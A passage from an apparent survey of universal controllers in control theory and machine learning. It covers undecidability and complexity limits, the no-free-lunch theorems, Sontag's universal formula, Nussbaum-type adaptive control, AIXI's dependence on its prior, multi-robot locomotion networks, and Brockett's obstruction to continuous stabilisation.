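| Partly observed, no step limit, discounted rewards | Approximate the best total as closely as one likes, but not decide whether it exceeds a threshold | Fijalkow and colleagues; Madani and colleagues |
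| Partly observed, no step limit: the probability of reaching a target | Decide whether some policy reaches it with probability 1, but not approximate the best probability in general | Fijalkow and colleagues |
| Partly observed, no step limit: the probability of avoiding bad states forever | Approximate the best probability | Fijalkow and colleagues |
| Linear plant, fully observed, no limit on inputs: whether a state can reach the origin | Decide it in polynomial time | Blondel and Tsitsiklis |

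Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description. Discounting helps because rewards in the distant future barely affect the total. If each step's reward is at most 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, all the rewards after the first hundred steps add less than 0.0003 to the total.

Undecidability limits training procedures, but it does not show that a solvable problem lacks a controller. For the seven-state plant, a program can try every sequence of inputs, shortest first, and calculate each probability exactly. The program eventually finds a good sequence if one exists and runs forever if none does, so brute force solves every solvable problem of this kind. However, no computable formula can bound in advance how long the search might take. With such a formula, a program that had found nothing by the limit could stop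 and correctly report that there is no solution, and the problem would be decidable.

Many decidable problems also cannot be solved in practice. One of the survey's examples is scheduling a network of queues. About n² numbers describe a network with n servers, but the network has at least 2ⁿ states, since each queue can be empty or nonempty. Any algorithm that schedules every such network optimally needs exponential time in the worst case.

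Structure sometimes makes a large problem easy. Suppose a player chooses one of N slot machines at each step, and only the chosen machine changes state. The number of joint states is exponential in N, yet Gittins's algorithm finds the best move in polynomial time. If the other machines also change state, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, which is strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

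These results concern whole classes of problems, including their hardest members, so they do not imply that a particular problem, such as balancing a pole on a cart, is hard. Blondel and Tsitsiklis themselves warn against giving up on a problem because its class is hard, since people routinely solve many such problems in practice, exactly or approximately.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

A training procedure often works without a description of the plant. It tests a controller and uses the resulting score to select the next one to test. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) analyses this kind of search in general. Its theorems cover optimisation over a finite set of candidates, and they apply to control only when the candidates are controllers.

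In their setting, a problem is a table that assigns a score to each candidate. An algorithm picks each new candidate using the scores of those it has already tried, and they compare algorithms after each has tried the same number of different candidates. Averaged over all possible tables, every algorithm performs equally well by any measure that depends only on the scores of the candidates it has tried.

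A case with three candidates shows why. If each score is 0 or 1, there are eight possible tables of scores. Whichever candidate an algorithm tries first scores 1 in four of the tables. In the other four, whichever candidate it tries next scores 1 in two of them. Every algorithm therefore finds a score of 1 within two attempts in six of the eight tables. The rule for choosing the second candidate makes no difference, because across all the tables the first score gives no information about the others. For the same reason, a search that always moves to the best neighbouring candidate does no better on average than one that always moves to the worst.

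Wolpert had already published a similar theorem in 1996 about learning from examples. After a learner has seen two of the three scores, two tables are still possible, one in which the third score is 0 and one in which it is 1, so no method of predicting that score beats guessing on average.

These theorems concern how good a learning procedure's results are after a given number of attempts. They do not prove that no universal learning procedure can exist, though people sometimes cite them as proof of this. On a finite set, a procedure that tries every candidate finds the best one in every table. The limitation is still serious, because a controller with ten 32-bit weights has about 10⁹⁶ possible settings, too many to try.

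The usual reply is that the average includes a huge number of problems that nobody will ever meet. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, make this point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs given data. Because there are few short programs, fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Almost every table in the average is therefore patternless, while the data people learn from are full of patterns. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share a lot of structure, that neural networks are well suited to it, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning from simple data.

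The one-number plant has this kind of structure. For small x, the controller u = −kx gives next x = (2 − k)x. With k = 0.5, the distance from the target grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, and with k = 0.9 it grows by a factor of 1.1. These two scores are a good reason to try a larger k, and the best value is 2. If the scores were assigned at random, these two would not help predict the score for any other k.

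The reply is convincing against using the theorems to dismiss learning in general. It is compatible with the theorems, since Wolpert and Macready also hold that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it faces. But it rests on an empirical claim about those problems, which could be true of most plants but false of a particular one. A preference for simplicity doesn't help with the two doors, because a world with the trap on the left is as simple as one with the trap on the right.

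## Controllers that are universal within a stated class

No controller solves every control problem, but one controller or formula can solve every problem in a narrower class, such as controlling all plants of a certain form. Control theorists have proved several such results, and robotics researchers have trained networks with a similar aim. The usefulness of each result depends on which problems its class excludes and on what someone must supply before the controller can run.

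### Sontag's formula

Eduardo Sontag's universal formula of 1989 stabilises plants of the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x' is the rate at which the state changes. The function f describes how the plant moves without any input, and g describes how the input pushes it. Engineers call such plants control-affine. The cart with a pole is one, because its accelerations change in proportion to changes in the force.

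To use the formula, one must know f and g and also have a control Lyapunov function V. This function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a valley, and at every state except the target some input makes it fall. (The states below any given height must also form a bounded region.) For a plant with one input, V changes at the rate

A + Bu

where A is the rate without any input and B is the extra rate per unit of input. In symbols, A = ∇V·f and B = ∇V·g. If B is not zero, a large enough input of the right sign makes V fall. The condition on V therefore matters only at states where B is zero, and there A must already be negative.

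Artstein had shown in 1983 that a plant with such a function has a stabilising controller. Sontag gave an explicit one:

u = −(A + √(A² + B⁴))/B when B ≠ 0, and u = 0 when B = 0.

The formula comes from setting the rate of change of V, which is A + Bu, equal to −√(A² + B⁴) and solving for u. This rate is negative unless A and B are both zero, and the condition on V rules that out everywhere except at the target. V therefore keeps falling, and the state approaches the target.

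The B⁴ term keeps the input from jumping. Where B is close to zero, A is negative and A + √(A² + B⁴) is about B⁴/(2|A|), so u is about −B³/(2|A|), which shrinks smoothly to zero. If we instead chose the input to make V fall at a constant rate of 1, it would be −(A + 1)/B, which can grow without limit as B shrinks.

For the plant x' = x + u with V = x²/2, V changes at the rate x·x' = x² + xu, so A = x² and B = x. The formula gives

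u = −(x² + √(x⁴ + x⁴))/x = −(1 + √2)x

and the plant then follows x' = −√2x, which halves the distance to the target about every 0.49 units of time. If we use V = x² instead, the same formula gives u = −(1 + √5)x. Both controllers work, so the formula depends on V even when two choices of V rank all the states in the same order.

This example has no limit on the input. If u must lie between −1 and 1, the lowest possible rate of change of V is x² − |x|, which is negative only when x is between −1 and 1. V is then a control Lyapunov function only on that interval, which is also the plant's recoverable set, as it was for the one-number plant.

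A different problem can arise near the target. In the plant x' = x + x²u, the input has less effect as x shrinks, and a positive x falls only if u is below −1/x. At x = 0.01, u must be below −100. To avoid such cases, V needs the small control property, as defined in *On unifying control barrier and Lyapunov functions using QP and Sontag's formula* (2024). This property means that near the target a continuous controller can make V fall without a jump in the input at the target itself.

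Researchers have since adapted the formula to random disturbances, unknown constants and other settings. *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024) describes these extensions as too numerous to survey comprehensively. *Contractor-Expander and Universal Inverse Optimal Positive Nonlinear Control* (2026) extends the formula to plants whose states and inputs must stay positive, such as populations of predators and prey. A positive input can lower V only where B is negative, so V must fall by itself wherever B is zero or positive. That condition is enough for a stabilising formula. For a formula that is also optimal for some cost function, the paper requires A + B to be negative at those states, so the stronger guarantee covers fewer plants.

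The main difficulty is finding a control Lyapunov function V. Sontag's formula turns a known V into a controller, but no comparable formula produces V for an arbitrary plant.

### One network for many plants

A practical controller usually has to keep the plant safe as well as stabilise it. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, extend the formula to any number of such requirements. They describe the safe region with a function h that is positive inside it and negative outside. The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate that shrinks to zero at the edge, so the state cannot cross. (The usual name for such an h is a control barrier function.)

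Each requirement then has the same form as the condition on V, namely Aᵢ + Bᵢ·u < 0, where u may now have several components. Among the inputs that satisfy all the requirements, Mestres and colleagues choose the one that minimises

the sum over i of (|Bᵢ|² + |u|²) / (2|Aᵢ + Bᵢ·u|).

Each term becomes very large when its requirement is close to failing, so the minimum stays away from the limits. With a single input and a single requirement, Sontag's formula gives the exact minimum. With more requirements there is no such formula, so a computer has to solve a minimisation problem repeatedly while the plant is moving. Mestres and colleagues train a network to output the solution directly.

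The network receives the coefficients Aᵢ and Bᵢ instead of the state. For two control inputs and two requirements, it takes seven numbers: two A's, two B's with two components each, and one number for their scale. It takes seven whether the plant has three state variables or 300. The paper notes that one network can therefore serve every safe stabilisation problem with a given number of control inputs.

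The approximation theorem supports this claim only on a closed, bounded set of coefficients. Rescaling makes the coefficients bounded, but the set of coefficients for which some input meets every requirement does not include its boundary. The theorem covers any closed subset of that set, which can come arbitrarily close to the boundary. High accuracy may also require many weights. The paper cites a bound under which the number of weights grows as (1/ε)^(Nm) for tolerance ε, N requirements and m inputs. Under this bound, halving ε takes 16 times as many weights with two inputs and two requirements, and 2¹⁰⁰ times as many with ten of each.

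The network learns a calculation that all these problems share. Someone must still supply f, g, V and h for each plant, and V and h must be compatible. For example, when an obstacle lies directly between the plant and the target, moving towards the target may be the only way to reduce V, but the constraint on h rules that out.

Mestres and colleagues trained a network on 25,113 examples and used it unchanged in simulations of two plants with two inputs each. It steered a point around three discs and steered a unicycle past a curved boundary. All the runs they show stayed safe. The unicycle converged to its target, but the point reached only a small neighbourhood of its own.

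The case with ten inputs and ten requirements is weaker evidence for a universal network, because the network's last layer was retrained on 40,000 samples from that particular problem to improve accuracy. Even then, V sometimes rose slightly near the target. The paper acknowledges that the network alone has no guarantee of safety or stability. Adding a step that moves the network's output into the permitted set provides that guarantee, but the controller is then no longer smooth. In the two-input examples, the controller with this step took about 0.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.05 for the network alone and 1.7 for a standard method that solves an optimisation problem at each state.

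### Not knowing which way the input pushes

Sontag's formula needs g, so it can't be used when nobody knows which way the input pushes the plant. Adaptive controllers can handle some of these cases by adjusting themselves as they run. The simplest class is

x' = ax + bu

where a is any number and b is any number except zero. The controller observes x but knows neither a nor b, and there is no limit on u.

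No memoryless rule, meaning one in which u depends only on the current x, works for both signs of b. Take a = 1 and a state x above 0, from which x must fall to reach the target. This requires u < −x if b = 1 and u > x if b = −1, and no value of u satisfies both.

Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every plant in this class, and Nussbaum disproved the conjecture in 1983, as *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts. His idea leads to the controller

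u = N(k)x, with k' = x² and N(k) = k² cos k.

The controller's memory is the number k, which adds up x² over time. It never falls, and it rises quickly while x is large. As k rises, N(k) swings between larger and larger positive and negative values, so the controller pushes in both directions with growing force. Once a push works, x shrinks, k stops rising and N(k) settles.

To see why k can't grow forever, consider how fast x²/2 changes. Its rate is x·x' = (a + bN(k))x², and since x² = k', this equals (a + bN(k))k'. Adding up both sides from a start at k = 0 gives

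x²/2 = x(0)²/2 + ak + b(k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k).

The left side is never negative. If k grew without limit, the term bk² sin k would outgrow all the others and make the right side negative for some values of k, whatever the sign of b. That is impossible, so k must stay bounded. Since k is the running total of x², that total is finite. Because x also cannot change abruptly while k is bounded, it must go to 0.

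Many other choices of N work. *A survey of modularized backstepping control design approaches to nonlinear ODE systems* (2023) gives the general condition that the average of N from 0 to s must reach arbitrarily large positive and arbitrarily large negative values as s grows. It isn't enough for N itself to reach such values. For example, k sin k does, but its average stays bounded. With this choice of N and with a = 2 and b = 1, the term ak always outweighs the contribution from N, so k never stops rising.

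The proof doesn't bound the plant's behavior before it settles. The table shows one run with a = 1 and b = −1, starting at x = 1, with the states calculated from the equation above.

| k | N(k) | State x | Input u | Effect on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | grows by itself |
| 2 | −1.7 | 2.2 | −3.6 | the input makes it grow faster |
| 4 | −10.5 | 6.4 | −67 | the input makes it grow much faster |
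| 5 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 50 | falls |
| 6 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 103 | falls fast |
| about 6.13 | about 37 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 | settles |

The state reaches about 7.1, and the input peaks at about 140. If the sign of b were known, the controller could use u = 2x, and its input would never exceed 2. If b is 1 instead, Nussbaum's controller happens to push in the right direction earlier, and x peaks at only 2.3.

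Because the class has no limit on the input, the controller can undo any mistake, unlike opening the wrong door of the two. Trial and error is therefore mathematically safe, though an engineer would be unlikely to accept it on a real motor.

Later work tries to reduce these drawbacks. *Novel Nussbaum-Type Function based Safe Adaptive Distributed Consensus Control* (2022) reports that functions N with exponentially growing swings cause dramatic shocks early in a run, and proposes one whose swings grow longer but stay bounded in size. A constant disturbance is also a problem because it keeps x away from 0, so k keeps rising until N(k) changes sign again and drives x further away. A common remedy is to stop raising k when x is within a chosen distance of the target. *Funnel control* (2023) confirms that controllers of this type still work when the sign is unknown.

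In 1985, Mårtensson showed that to stabilise a linear plant with any number of inputs and outputs, it is enough to know the order (the number of memory variables) of some linear controller that would stabilise it. His adaptive controller sweeps through the controllers of that order until one works. The plant may be under a destabilising controller for much of this search, so the transients can be enormous.

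### AIXI and all computable environments

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent for a far larger class, roughly every environment whose behaviour a computer program can generate, including random ones. It needs a reward signal and a rule for discounting later rewards, but no description of the environment. Instead, it has a prior that gives every environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν). A standard choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν (its Kolmogorov complexity), so an environment with a ten-bit shortest program gets a weight of 1/1024.

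The weights define a mixture of all the environments,

ξ(observations and rewards, given actions) = Σ w(ν) ν(observations and rewards, given actions)

and AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, assuming that it also acts optimally later. As observations arrive, environments that predicted them poorly lose weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) accordingly describes AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent with respect to its prior.

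No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all the environments with these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) stresses that AIXI is optimal in this precise sense and need not earn the most reward in each environment. Hutter's earlier exposition, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states that no universal agent can in general eventually do as well as an agent that knows its environment from the start.

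AIXI is also incomputable, even with unlimited time and memory. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter show that no program can produce a sequence of guesses that always converges to AIXI's next action. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and it can be impossible to confirm a tie. They also construct a version that comes within any chosen ε of the optimum, and a program's guesses can converge to this version's actions. However, someone running the program would not know when its current guess was good enough.

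A more basic problem is that the prior depends on the choice of programming language, or formally of universal Turing machine, because that choice determines the length of the shortest program. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

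The main construction starts with any computable policy, however poor. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. This environment has a weight of ½, and the original mixture has a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains 99 per cent sure that deviating would end all reward, and it expects any deviation to have a value below 0.01, out of a maximum of 1. It therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects the policy's value to exceed 0.01.

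For example, suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior earns an average reward of ⅓ per bit, while random guessing earns ½.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the languages behind such a prior are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs translate between languages with few extra bits would not rule out the dogmatic language. By their bound, with ε = 0.01, programs in the original language need only seven extra bits to run in it. They also show that any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes close to the highest possible average reward under some prior. AIXI is therefore optimal only relative to a given prior.

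More exploration would help the agent discover that its prior is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. But the class of all computable environments contains traps, so exploring can be fatal. Leike and Hutter discuss one agent that approaches the optimal value on average in every environment, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note that the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the optimal value in Markov decision processes where the agent looks further and further ahead and can always get back to every state, which rules out traps.

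### One controller for many robot bodies

In robotics, a "universal controller" is usually a single trained network that drives many different bodies. Much of the recent work follows *MetaMorph* (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2022). Its class contains more than 10¹⁸ simulated robots, each with a sphere for a head and cylinders for limbs. Gupta, Fan and colleagues trained one transformer on 100 of these robots, with a reward for moving forward. The transformer takes in a description of each limb and joint and its measured position and speed, and outputs motor commands.

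On flat ground and among obstacles, the shared network matched the average reward of 100 networks trained separately, one for each body, but it did slightly worse on rough terrain. Without the descriptions of the bodies, it failed to learn to control the varied set. Gupta and colleagues also tested the network, without further training, on 400 altered robots for each of several properties, such as density and limb shape. It still performed well in most of these tests, but performance dropped when they changed the joints' range of motion, a change that can require a different gait. On 100 entirely new bodies, the network started well and needed only a third to a half as much training as a new network. All of these tests were in simulation, as *PolyMorph* (2026) notes.

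Later projects use more bodies and real robots. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods, used 817 of them for training and kept the rest for testing. The researchers trained an expert controller for each body, using over two trillion simulated steps in total, and then trained one network to imitate the experts. Performance on the held-out bodies rose with the number of training bodies. It levelled off at around 100 for quadrupeds and hexapods but was still improving for humanoids, which fall more easily. Without further training, the network controlled two real robots as they walked, a Unitree Go2 quadruped and a Unitree H1 humanoid, which were not among the training bodies. When the researchers reduced the range of one of the quadruped's knees by 20 per cent, the robot walked with a stable limp.

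Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained a network on up to ten million bodies per training run, made by varying 50 robots. The network transferred to unseen real humanoids and quadrupeds. These are strong results, since a new body changes both the plant and the number of inputs. But they are measurements, and no theorem covers every body in the class. Held-out bodies from the same generator also resemble the training bodies more than an arbitrary robot would.

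A controller sometimes lacks an accurate description of the robot's body, for instance after damage. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains a controller with the true description, then trains a second module to estimate that description from recent observations. *LocoFormer* (2025) uses a long history of observations to control both legged and wheeled robots in the real world. Like Nussbaum's controller, these systems use memory to identify the plant they are controlling. Controlling such a wide range of robots takes a lot of computation. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) considers this an obstacle to practical use and therefore limits its controller to quadrupeds.

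Averages can hide large differences between bodies. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) ran one controller on seven real humanoids without further training. The average error in forward speed was between 0.06 and 0.13 metres per second. The error was about a quarter larger than in simulation on the best robot and twice as large on the worst. In *RecMorph* (2026), a controller shared by four quadrupeds cut the speed error by 76 per cent relative to the best earlier shared controller. However, it fell in about 77 per cent of trials in one test, while the comparison controller fell in 28 per cent.

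Manipulation seems harder than walking. *RoboMorpher* (2026) reports average success rates of 56 and 23 per cent on two sets of tasks for the best method it tested that commands the joints directly. Commanding the hand's position instead gave 70 and 32 per cent.

The clearest failures on unseen bodies come from *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), which trained small humanoids to stand up after a fall. The researchers trained on six of seven robots and tested on the seventh, repeating this for each robot. The success rate was 72 per cent for one robot and between 17 and 42 per cent for the other six. The paper concludes that one policy can recover most unseen robots of this size, which is a generous reading because most attempts failed on six of the seven. It also recommends adding unusual bodies to the training set, which would improve the worst results by widening the range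 of bodies the controller has already seen.

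## Does a universal approximator make a universal controller?

If we set unsolvable problems aside, universal approximation seems to give every remaining control problem a network that solves it. The argument has four steps:

1. A solvable control problem has a control law that solves it.
2. The law is a function of the plant's state.
3. Networks can approximate functions as closely as one likes.
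4. So some network solves the problem.

The approximation theorem covers only continuous functions on a closed, bounded region, so the argument works only if the law is continuous and the plant stays in such a region. Any controller close enough to a working one must also work. Two ramp units reproduce the clipped law for the one-number plant (next x = 2x + u) exactly, so that case needs no approximation. But some solvable problems can't be solved by any continuous law.

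### The argument in print

Chen and Chang (1994), in *Universal neural controllers*, define a collection of neural controllers as universal if, for any controllable process, some controller in the collection can control it. They study radial-basis networks, whose units respond according to how far the input is from a centre. Their abstract reports that these networks are universal approximators and, as an application of that result, that "any given controllable process" can be controlled by one.

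Whether this is true depends on what "controllable" means. If it means that some continuous law controls the process, the conclusion is at least plausible. In control theory, it normally means that suitable inputs can steer the process from any state to any other. Under that definition, the conclusion is false if control includes stabilisation, as a counterexample published by Brockett in 1983 shows.

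Fuzzy control, which turns operators' rules of thumb into a numerical control law, has the same approximation property. Lea and Kreinovich (1995) note in *Intelligent Control Makes Sense Even Without Expert Knowledge* that such rules can approximate any continuous control strategy. The approximation theorem for fuzzy rules establishes this claim, which is only about the strategy.

Asikis, Böttcher and Antulov-Fantulin (2021), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Control of Dynamics on Graphs*, train networks to control systems of more than a thousand coupled equations, including models of epidemics and oscillators. Their proposition explicitly requires that the target state is reachable and that the control function reaching it is continuous or Lebesgue integrable (a much weaker condition, which allows jumps). Under these conditions, a universal approximation theorem implies that some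 network approximates the control function.

These conditions rule out unreachable targets, but the proposition is still about the function, not how the plant behaves when the approximation controls it. For a function that is merely integrable, the theorems bound only the average error, so the network can be badly wrong near a jump. Asikis and colleagues also use "learn" to mean "approximate", as Hornik did.

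### A plant that no continuous rule stabilises

Brockett's example has three state variables and two inputs:

x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, x₃' = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁

The inputs move x₁ and x₂ directly, and x₃ changes only as a side effect. As the point (x₁, x₂) moves, x₃ changes by twice the area that the line from the origin to the point sweeps out. Anticlockwise motion counts as positive and clockwise as negative.

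Suppose the plant starts at (0, 0, 2) and the target is the origin. No input lowers x₃ immediately, because x₁ and x₂ are both zero. The plant can reach the origin by moving (x₁, x₂) clockwise around a square of area 1, taking one unit of time per side.

| Move | u₁ | u₂ | State afterwards (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | (1, 0, 0) |
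| 4 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The controller can reach the origin from any other state. It first moves (x₁, x₂) straight to (0, 0), which sweeps out no area and leaves x₃ unchanged. It then drives around a square of area |x₃|/2 in the direction that brings x₃ to 0.

Yet no continuous memoryless rule stabilises the plant there. Brockett proved that such a rule can exist only if states and inputs near the target can produce every sufficiently small velocity, in every direction.

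With one state variable, a stabilising rule must make the velocity positive to the left of the target and negative to the right. If the rule is continuous, the velocity must therefore take every value close to zero.

Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* outlines Brockett's argument for more variables. A stable target has a closed surface around it on which all motion points inwards. If p is a small enough constant velocity, subtracting it from the motion everywhere leaves the motion on the surface pointing inwards, so the altered plant cannot leave. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a state inside the surface where the altered plant is at rest, which means the original velocity there is p.

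Brockett's plant fails this test, as *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows. No combination of state and input produces the velocity p = (0, 0, ε) when ε is not zero, because the first two components require u₁ = u₂ = 0, which makes x₃' zero as well.

A network built from continuous units is a continuous function of its inputs. If it receives only the current state, it cannot stabilise this plant, no matter how large it is or how its weights were set.

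Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning*, gives an example of how a reasonable rule fails. The rule chooses inputs to reduce V = (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2, half the squared distance from the target:

u₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₃, u₂ = −x₂ − x₁x₃

Under this rule, x₃ shrinks at the rate x₃(x₁² + x₂²), while x₁² + x₂² shrinks exponentially whatever the value of x₃. As a result, x₃ levels off before reaching zero. The plant comes to rest with x₃ at about 1.99 if it starts from (0.1, 0, 2), and it never moves if it starts from (0, 0, 2).

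A better choice of V would not help. If the plant had a control Lyapunov function with the small control property, Sontag's formula would turn it into a continuous stabilising rule, but Brockett's condition excludes every such rule.

Accepting a small ball around the target instead of the exact point does not help either. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) extends Brockett's condition to closed, bounded sets with a nonzero Euler characteristic, a number that describes a set's shape. A solid ball has an Euler characteristic of 1, so no continuous memoryless rule can stabilize even a small ball around the target. A ring has an Euler characteristic of 0, so this result does not exclude a controller that circles the target forever.

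Sontag shows that a change of variables turns the equations of a shopping cart into Brockett's plant. The cart has three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading, and two inputs, one for driving and one for steering. It cannot slide sideways, but it can reach a spot beside it through a series of moves, as in parallel parking. The same obstruction applies to every plant that stays still without input and has fewer inputs than state variables, provided that the inputs push in independent directions at the target.

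Many other plants are unaffected. Coron, Praly and Teel (1995) recall in *Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems* that every controllable linear plant has a continuous stabilising law. A designer can apply Brockett's condition before training anything, and *Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization* (2022) recommends such tests because they save people from searching for feedback laws that do not exist.

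### Direct and inverse problems

Sontag (1992), in *Feedback stabilization using two-hidden-layer nets*, explains why approximation theorems mislead people about control. A direct problem is to approximate a given continuous function. An inverse problem is to find an input for which a given function produces a desired output. Control is often an inverse problem, since the designer knows how inputs affect the plant and wants an input with a particular effect. Several inputs may have that effect, and there may be no continuous way to choose among them.

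A plant with one state variable, which Sontag uses elsewhere, shows how this happens:

x' = x[(u − 1)² − (x − 1)][(u + 1)² + (x − 2)]

The target is x = 0. At x = 1.5, the inputs u = −1 and u = 1 both give x' = −2.625, so either one moves x towards the target. The input halfway between them, u = 0, gives x' = 0.375, which moves x away.

At x = 1, only inputs between −2 and 0 lower x, and at x = 2, only inputs between 0 and 2 do. A continuous rule that works at both states must therefore give u = 0 at some state between them, where x rises. A rule that jumps once, applying u = −1 when x is at most 1.5 and u = 1 when x is greater, avoids this and brings every starting state to the target.

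Now suppose a network of continuous units approximates the jump with a very steep rise from −1 to 1 around x = 1.5. Starting from x = 5, the state falls until it enters the interval where the rise occurs, and u drops from 1 towards 0. When u reaches about 0.29, the velocity is zero and the plant stops, still about 1.5 from the target. A steeper rise narrows the interval in which the network differs from the jump rule, but every path from above still has to cross it.

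Networks of threshold units, whose output jumps between 0 and 1, can solve such problems. Sontag's theorem in *Analysis and Regulation of Nonlinear Systems* applies to a plant that moves in discrete steps according to a smooth rule, provided that every state has a sequence of inputs that drives it to the target and that a linear controller works close to the target. For any closed, bounded set of starting states, some network with two hidden layers of threshold units then stabilises the plant from the whole set. The networks may also have direct connections from input to output, which supply a linear term. For some of these plants and sets of starting states, no network with one hidden layer is enough, however many units it has.

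The negative result also holds for networks with one hidden layer of units that use tanh, a common S-shaped function. The theorem does not cover Brockett's plant, because no linear controller stabilises it, even near the target.

A second hidden layer lets a network change its action inside a bounded region without also changing it far away. With two state variables, a threshold unit in the first layer switches along an entire straight line. If that is the only hidden layer, the output jumps by the same amount all along the line, except where it crosses another unit's line. A second-layer unit can be set to switch on only when four first-layer units are all on, which confines its effect to a rectangle.

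Sontag gives the example of a four-link robotic arm. Unknown disturbances move the first two joints, and the controller must set the last two so that the tip reaches a given position. For particular link lengths and joint limits, a network with two hidden layers can solve this problem, but a network with only one cannot. He notes that most experiments at the time used a single hidden layer because of what he calls an incorrect intuition based on the approximation theorems.

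A network that learns from people can also fail when a task has more than one solution. Suppose demonstrators drive a robot towards a tree, and half steer 30 degrees left while the other half steer 30 degrees right. A network learns to predict the steering angle by minimizing the mean squared error. Steering left gives a squared error of 0 for half the demonstrations and 60² = 3,600 for the other half, an average of 1,800. Steering straight ahead gives a squared error of 30² = 900 for all of them, so the rule with the lowest mean squared error drives into the tree.

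An uneven split may not help. If 70 per cent of the demonstrators steer left, the lowest error comes from steering 12 degrees left, but clearing the tree takes 20 degrees. The network can learn this average perfectly from unlimited data, so neither its size nor the amount of data causes the crash.

If every demonstrator approaching the tree steers left, the average of their actions is safe. But demonstrators might pass the tree on whichever side of the centre line they start from. A continuous network that imitates them on both sides must still steer straight ahead from somewhere near the line. Sontag makes the same point with a dog trying to reach a cat behind an obstacle. The dog has to go around one side or the other, so its direction must change abruptly somewhere.

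### Clocks, jumps, memory and chance

A rule can avoid Brockett's obstruction by depending on time as well as the state. Coron proved that this works for a large class of plants that stay still without input, provided that combinations of the available moves can produce motion in every direction, as the trip around the square does for x₃. Coron and colleagues report that, for any chosen period, such a plant has a smooth rule u(x, t) that repeats with that period and brings every starting state to the target.

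A clock lets the controller keep x₁ and x₂ moving in loops while x₃ is still too large, and shrink the loops as x₃ approaches zero. *Exponential Stabilization of Nonholonomic Systems by means of Oscillating Controls* (2015) gives an explicit rule of this kind for Brockett's plant that makes the state converge exponentially from every starting point. A network can receive the clock as two extra inputs, such as the sine and cosine of time, which stay bounded however long the controller runs.

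Coron and colleagues note that some plants that move without input are controllable from every state, yet no continuous rule u(x, t) stabilises them globally, even though such a rule can vary with time. For many of these plants, a time-varying rule still works near the target.

Another possibility is to allow a discontinuous rule. Sontag presents a theorem that he proved with Clarke, Ledyaev and Subbotin. Under this theorem, a plant has a stabilising rule that depends only on its state if and only if suitable inputs can drive every state to the target, while keeping states that start near the target close to it and keeping inputs bounded near it. For stabilisation, a solvable problem therefore does imply that a control law exists. The argument from universal approximation fails because it also assumes that the law is continuous.

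The theorem assumes that the controller measures the state, holds the input constant for a short time, then measures again, as a digital controller does. How often it must measure depends on the size of the starting region and the accuracy wanted.

Coron and colleagues use a different definition, due to Filippov, in which the velocity at a jump can be any average of the velocities around it. Under this definition, no discontinuous rule stabilises Brockett's plant. They defend the definition because arbitrarily small measurement errors can make a plant behave this way. For example, a controller at a boundary between "left" and "right" may keep switching between the two as its readings fluctuate.

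The disagreement is partly about how large the errors are relative to the time between measurements. If the controller holds each input long enough to move the plant clear of the boundary, a small error in the next measurement cannot reverse its choice of input. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* constructs a discontinuous rule that stabilises Brockett's plant despite errors in the inputs and small errors in the measurements, but only for restricted sampling schedules.

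Memory helps a robot near a tree, because the robot can remember which side it chose, but memory does not automatically remove Brockett's obstruction. Suppose we add a memory variable z to his plant, with a continuous update rule, and require z to settle at a fixed value too. The combined velocity (0, 0, ε, 0) is still impossible, so the same proof applies. Memory that keeps oscillating can serve as a clock, which makes the time-varying solution possible again.

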